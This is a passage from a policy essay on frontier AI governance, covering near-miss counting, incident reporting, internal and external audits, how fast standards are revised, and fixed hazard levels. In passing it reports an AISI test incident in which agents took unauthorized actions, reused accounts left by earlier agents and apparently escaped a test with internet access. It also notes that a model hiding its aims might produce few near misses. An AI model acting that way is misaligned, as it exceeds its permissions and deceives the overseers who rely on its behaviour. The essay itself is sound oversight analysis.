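| Chance of no disaster in ten years | 61% | 78% |

Ten years without a disaster would be likely whether or not the rule worked, so it would be very weak evidence about the rule's effect. To show with 95% confidence that disasters had become rarer than one every 20 years, regulators would need about 60 years without one (3/0.05, by the same method as for Halden's jailbreak tests). Even if the rule worked, the chance of a disaster during those 60 years would be nearly four in five.

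Regulators could count near misses to tell within a year whether the rule had an effect. If it had none, the chance of 25 or fewer near misses in a year would be less than 1 in 10,000.

For example, none of the 122 runs in AISI's incident caused known harm, so AISI would learn little about the new controls from another set of harmless runs. But about 8% of the runs included unauthorized actions. If runs were independent, around 35 without any unauthorized actions would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that this rate had fallen. In practice, AISI would need more, because agents in some runs reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

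This method can go wrong in two main ways. First, companies might stop reporting half of their near misses. The count would fall from 50 to 25, just as if the rule had worked, so someone has to check whether companies are leaving out near misses, as well as checking the reports they do file.

People may also count near misses that have little to do with the disaster they fear. On 20 April 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. The rig exploded that evening and killed 11 people. Its injury record reflected hazards such as slips and falls, and was almost useless for predicting a blowout. The problem is harder for frontier AI, because a model that was deliberately hiding its aims might cause very few near misses before it tried something serious. A low count would therefore be weak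 evidence that loss of control was unlikely.

### Who would report the faults?

The EU Code's short reporting deadlines apply mostly to events that have already done damage, though they also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. SB 53 would leave out many near misses, but it does include something like a feedback loop. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents it reviews, and another state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. The Carnegie report recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, since a summary of very few reports won't help revise the law.

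Regulators also have to decide how to treat a company that reports its own breach. Brundage wants governments to fine developers for breaking safety standards but reward them for reporting mistakes honestly. These aims conflict when the mistake is a breach. Aviation eased the conflict by having NASA collect the reports and the FAA impose the penalties. The EU's AI Office does both jobs for frontier models. AISI would be a more natural equivalent of NASA because it has technical staff and cannot fine anyone.

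The aviation system would not transfer perfectly to AI. An anonymous pilot's report could have come from any of many thousands of people, but a report of an agent escaping from a test of an unreleased frontier model may have only half a dozen companies as possible sources. Companies would therefore also need some protection from penalties to feel safe reporting. That protection should exclude concealment and deliberate breaches, or a developer could ignore a rule and then report itself to escape the fine.

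### Internal and external audits

The quality of reports depends on the people who notice problems and write them up. Internal auditors, who work for a company but answer to its board instead of its managers, can check whether problems inside the company are noticed and reported. Banks and large listed companies ordinarily have internal auditors, but most of the frameworks in the SaferAI study left them out.

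Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work into three levels:

| Level | What auditors would check | How fast findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether dangerous-capability tests and filters work | Fast | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response | Moderately fast | Medium |
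| Governance | Who can stop a release, and how staff raise concerns | Slowly | Low |

Companies already pay outsiders for some model tests, but Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that anyone checks the rest of the organization. The AISI incident suggests that leaving it unchecked is a mistake. Even without understanding why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, an auditor could have asked who had approved internet access for the agents, when they had last reconsidered it, and who was watching the runs.

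Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, led by a chief audit executive inside the company and supported by outside specialists. The executive can see confidential information, and the specialists bring skills and some independence. But the company still pays all of them, and the board may want good news as much as the managers do.

For that reason, many people also want external audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent experts secure access to confidential information so that they can check a developer's safety claims. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more access and an assessment of the company as a whole. At the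 fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

The same paper also usefully proposes that audit findings should expire. An auditor would list the assumptions behind a conclusion, such as "agents have no internet access during tests", and the conclusion would lapse automatically when an assumption stopped being true. AISI's old judgment about internet access had no such condition. A rule requiring someone to review it with each new generation of models might have prevented the incident.

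### Who would audit the auditors?

Audits can fail too. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects firms that audit listed companies and can punish or bar them, and a government agency approves the board's rules.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Such a body could also spread lessons between companies. If three auditors separately found that the same safeguard had failed at three developers, an overseer that read all their reports could notice the pattern and tell everyone, which no single auditor bound by confidentiality could do.

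Financial auditors check a company's books against detailed rules that took many decades to develop, but frontier AI has no equally developed rules for deciding whether a model is safe. An overseer could tell whether an auditor followed the agreed procedure, but even a perfectly conducted audit would provide little assurance if the standard were weak.

Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Halden might hire people to produce whatever documents the auditors counted, and its safety staff might spend their time filling in forms. Everyone would then pass, so the immature standard would appear to work well and nobody would see a reason to revise it.

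The best reply to concerns about box-ticking is to give auditors more freedom. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and to protect their criteria from gaming. The drawback is that two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same company. Some checklist items are also worth requiring, such as multifactor authentication.

Independence is harder to arrange. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organizations that assess AI models or sell related services. They know the subject well but could benefit if more companies had to buy audits. The paper recommends waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Such moves are common in this small field. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident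 reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September, after several companies called for independent evaluators to work inside them. The signatories want developers to embed several evaluation organizations that no frontier company owns or governs. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, keep control over what they write, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

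The first large test of adopting immature standards will come when the signatories of the White House accord hire their auditors, which they must do by 31 December. No accreditation scheme or overseer exists to determine who is qualified, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what a good audit looks like. This could still be worthwhile if the auditors publish their methods and what access they had, because outsiders need that information to improve on the audits.

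### Can revision keep up with the models?

Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. Measured against that interval, most standards change slowly:

| Revision or review | Time | 110-day intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, average gap between versions, February to July 2026 | 34 days | 0.3 |
| AISI's controls, from alarm to most testing resuming | 65 days | 0.6 |
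| EU Code, from opening meeting to final text | 283 days | 2.6 |
| EU Code, review cycle recommended by its chairs | 2 years | 6.6 |
| ISO/IEC standard, usual development time | 18–36 months | 5–10 |
| First harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, from request to legal effect | 41 months | 11 |

The main problem with the claim that revision keeps pace is that the fastest revisions came from organizations changing their own rules, which they could do without anyone else's consent. Nobody in frontier AI has yet consulted widely on rules that bind many companies and still revised them quickly.

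Aviation has also struggled to fix safety problems quickly, even with a well-funded regulator. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA ordered changes to the flight manual but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Before the fix was ready, a second plane crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two crashes, 132 days apart, killed 346 people. The time between them was only slightly longer than the interval between frontier AI releases.

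Early mistakes also do more harm when standards are revised slowly, which is one half of the evidence dilemma. In January 2025, for example, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order containing the American compute threshold, but the number survived in state laws. Companies plan around such a figure, lawyers learn it, and legislators elsewhere copy it because it already exists. The Carnegie report predicts that California's early choices about SB 53 will shape how the state manages risk for years, even though it treats the law as only a first step.

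Practices can become entrenched even if governments wait. Companies develop their own in the meantime, and later drafters tend to start from those because they are clearly feasible. Most of the EU Code's measures had company precedents. An early law can at least include a date for its own review or expiry, which company practices never have. Drafters can also put the numbers most likely to go out of date, such as thresholds, in an annex that a public body can amend without new legislation.

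### Does revision make a standard better?

Revisions to these standards have had mixed results so far. Later drafts of the EU Code tightened the definition of "state of the art" but dropped a specific security level. Anthropic and OpenAI made some parts of their frameworks clearer and relaxed others. The people in charge of a standard decide how it changes, and they are often under pressure to release a model.

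In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organizations, including Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders to object to companies setting their own rules. They asked Congress to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. These changes would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but companies would then lobby the government, as they did over the EU Code.

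The best reply to the worry about commercial pressure is that it also affects standards that are never revised. If developers weaken one of those, it stays weak. A review every year or two gives critics another chance to argue for changes, often with new incidents to cite. The summer's incidents gave ARI's letter an argument it couldn't have made a year earlier.

But critics need evidence that one version of a standard is safer than another. Aviation regulators can compare accident rates over millions of flights. Frontier AI has no comparable measure, so a company that wants a looser testing rule and a charity that wants a stricter one can each claim that experience supports them. A reliable count of near misses would help to settle such disputes, at least for the kinds of failure that produce near misses. Until someone collects one, anyone who accepts that revision improves standards is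 mostly trusting the people who revise them.

### Fixed hazard levels

The main alternative is for the government to decide in advance which safeguards each kind of model needs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, each with required safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to write the levels together, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities.

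This would fix one of the worst features of the EU Code. Halden and a more cautious rival could no longer put identical models in different risk tiers, because neither would write the tiers. Elected officials would also be responsible for deciding how much protection is enough. Examiners would see problems while a model was still in development, instead of learning about them from an incident report.

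The proposal borrows from two older systems, nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. The Energy Department categorizes a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. Biosafety levels work partly because a given virus usually stays about as dangerous from year to year. A frontier model is harder to classify because its abilities depend on how hard testers try to bring them out, and they can grow when someone gives the same model better tools.

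Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on biosafety levels, ran into this difficulty, and federal officials would have to use much the same tests. Fixed hazard levels therefore don't avoid the problem of immature methods, but they do change how unclear cases are decided. A company has a financial reason to put an ambiguous model in the lower level. A government could require the higher level's safeguards until better tests settled the question, although some harmless models would then be subject to unnecessary safeguards.

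The levels would also need revising, and the proposal partly allows for this by calling for tests against real incidents. A sensible version would fix the safeguards for each level by regulation and let a technical body update the tests that assign models to levels. Six months seems optimistic even for a first version. The EU Code took more than nine months, though its structure is simpler, and the American institute that would probably do much of the work has neither a permanent director nor a large budget.

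Congress is considering several ways to divide these powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR goes furthest, requiring official approval before any advanced model is released, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep revising SB 53 whichever bill passed.
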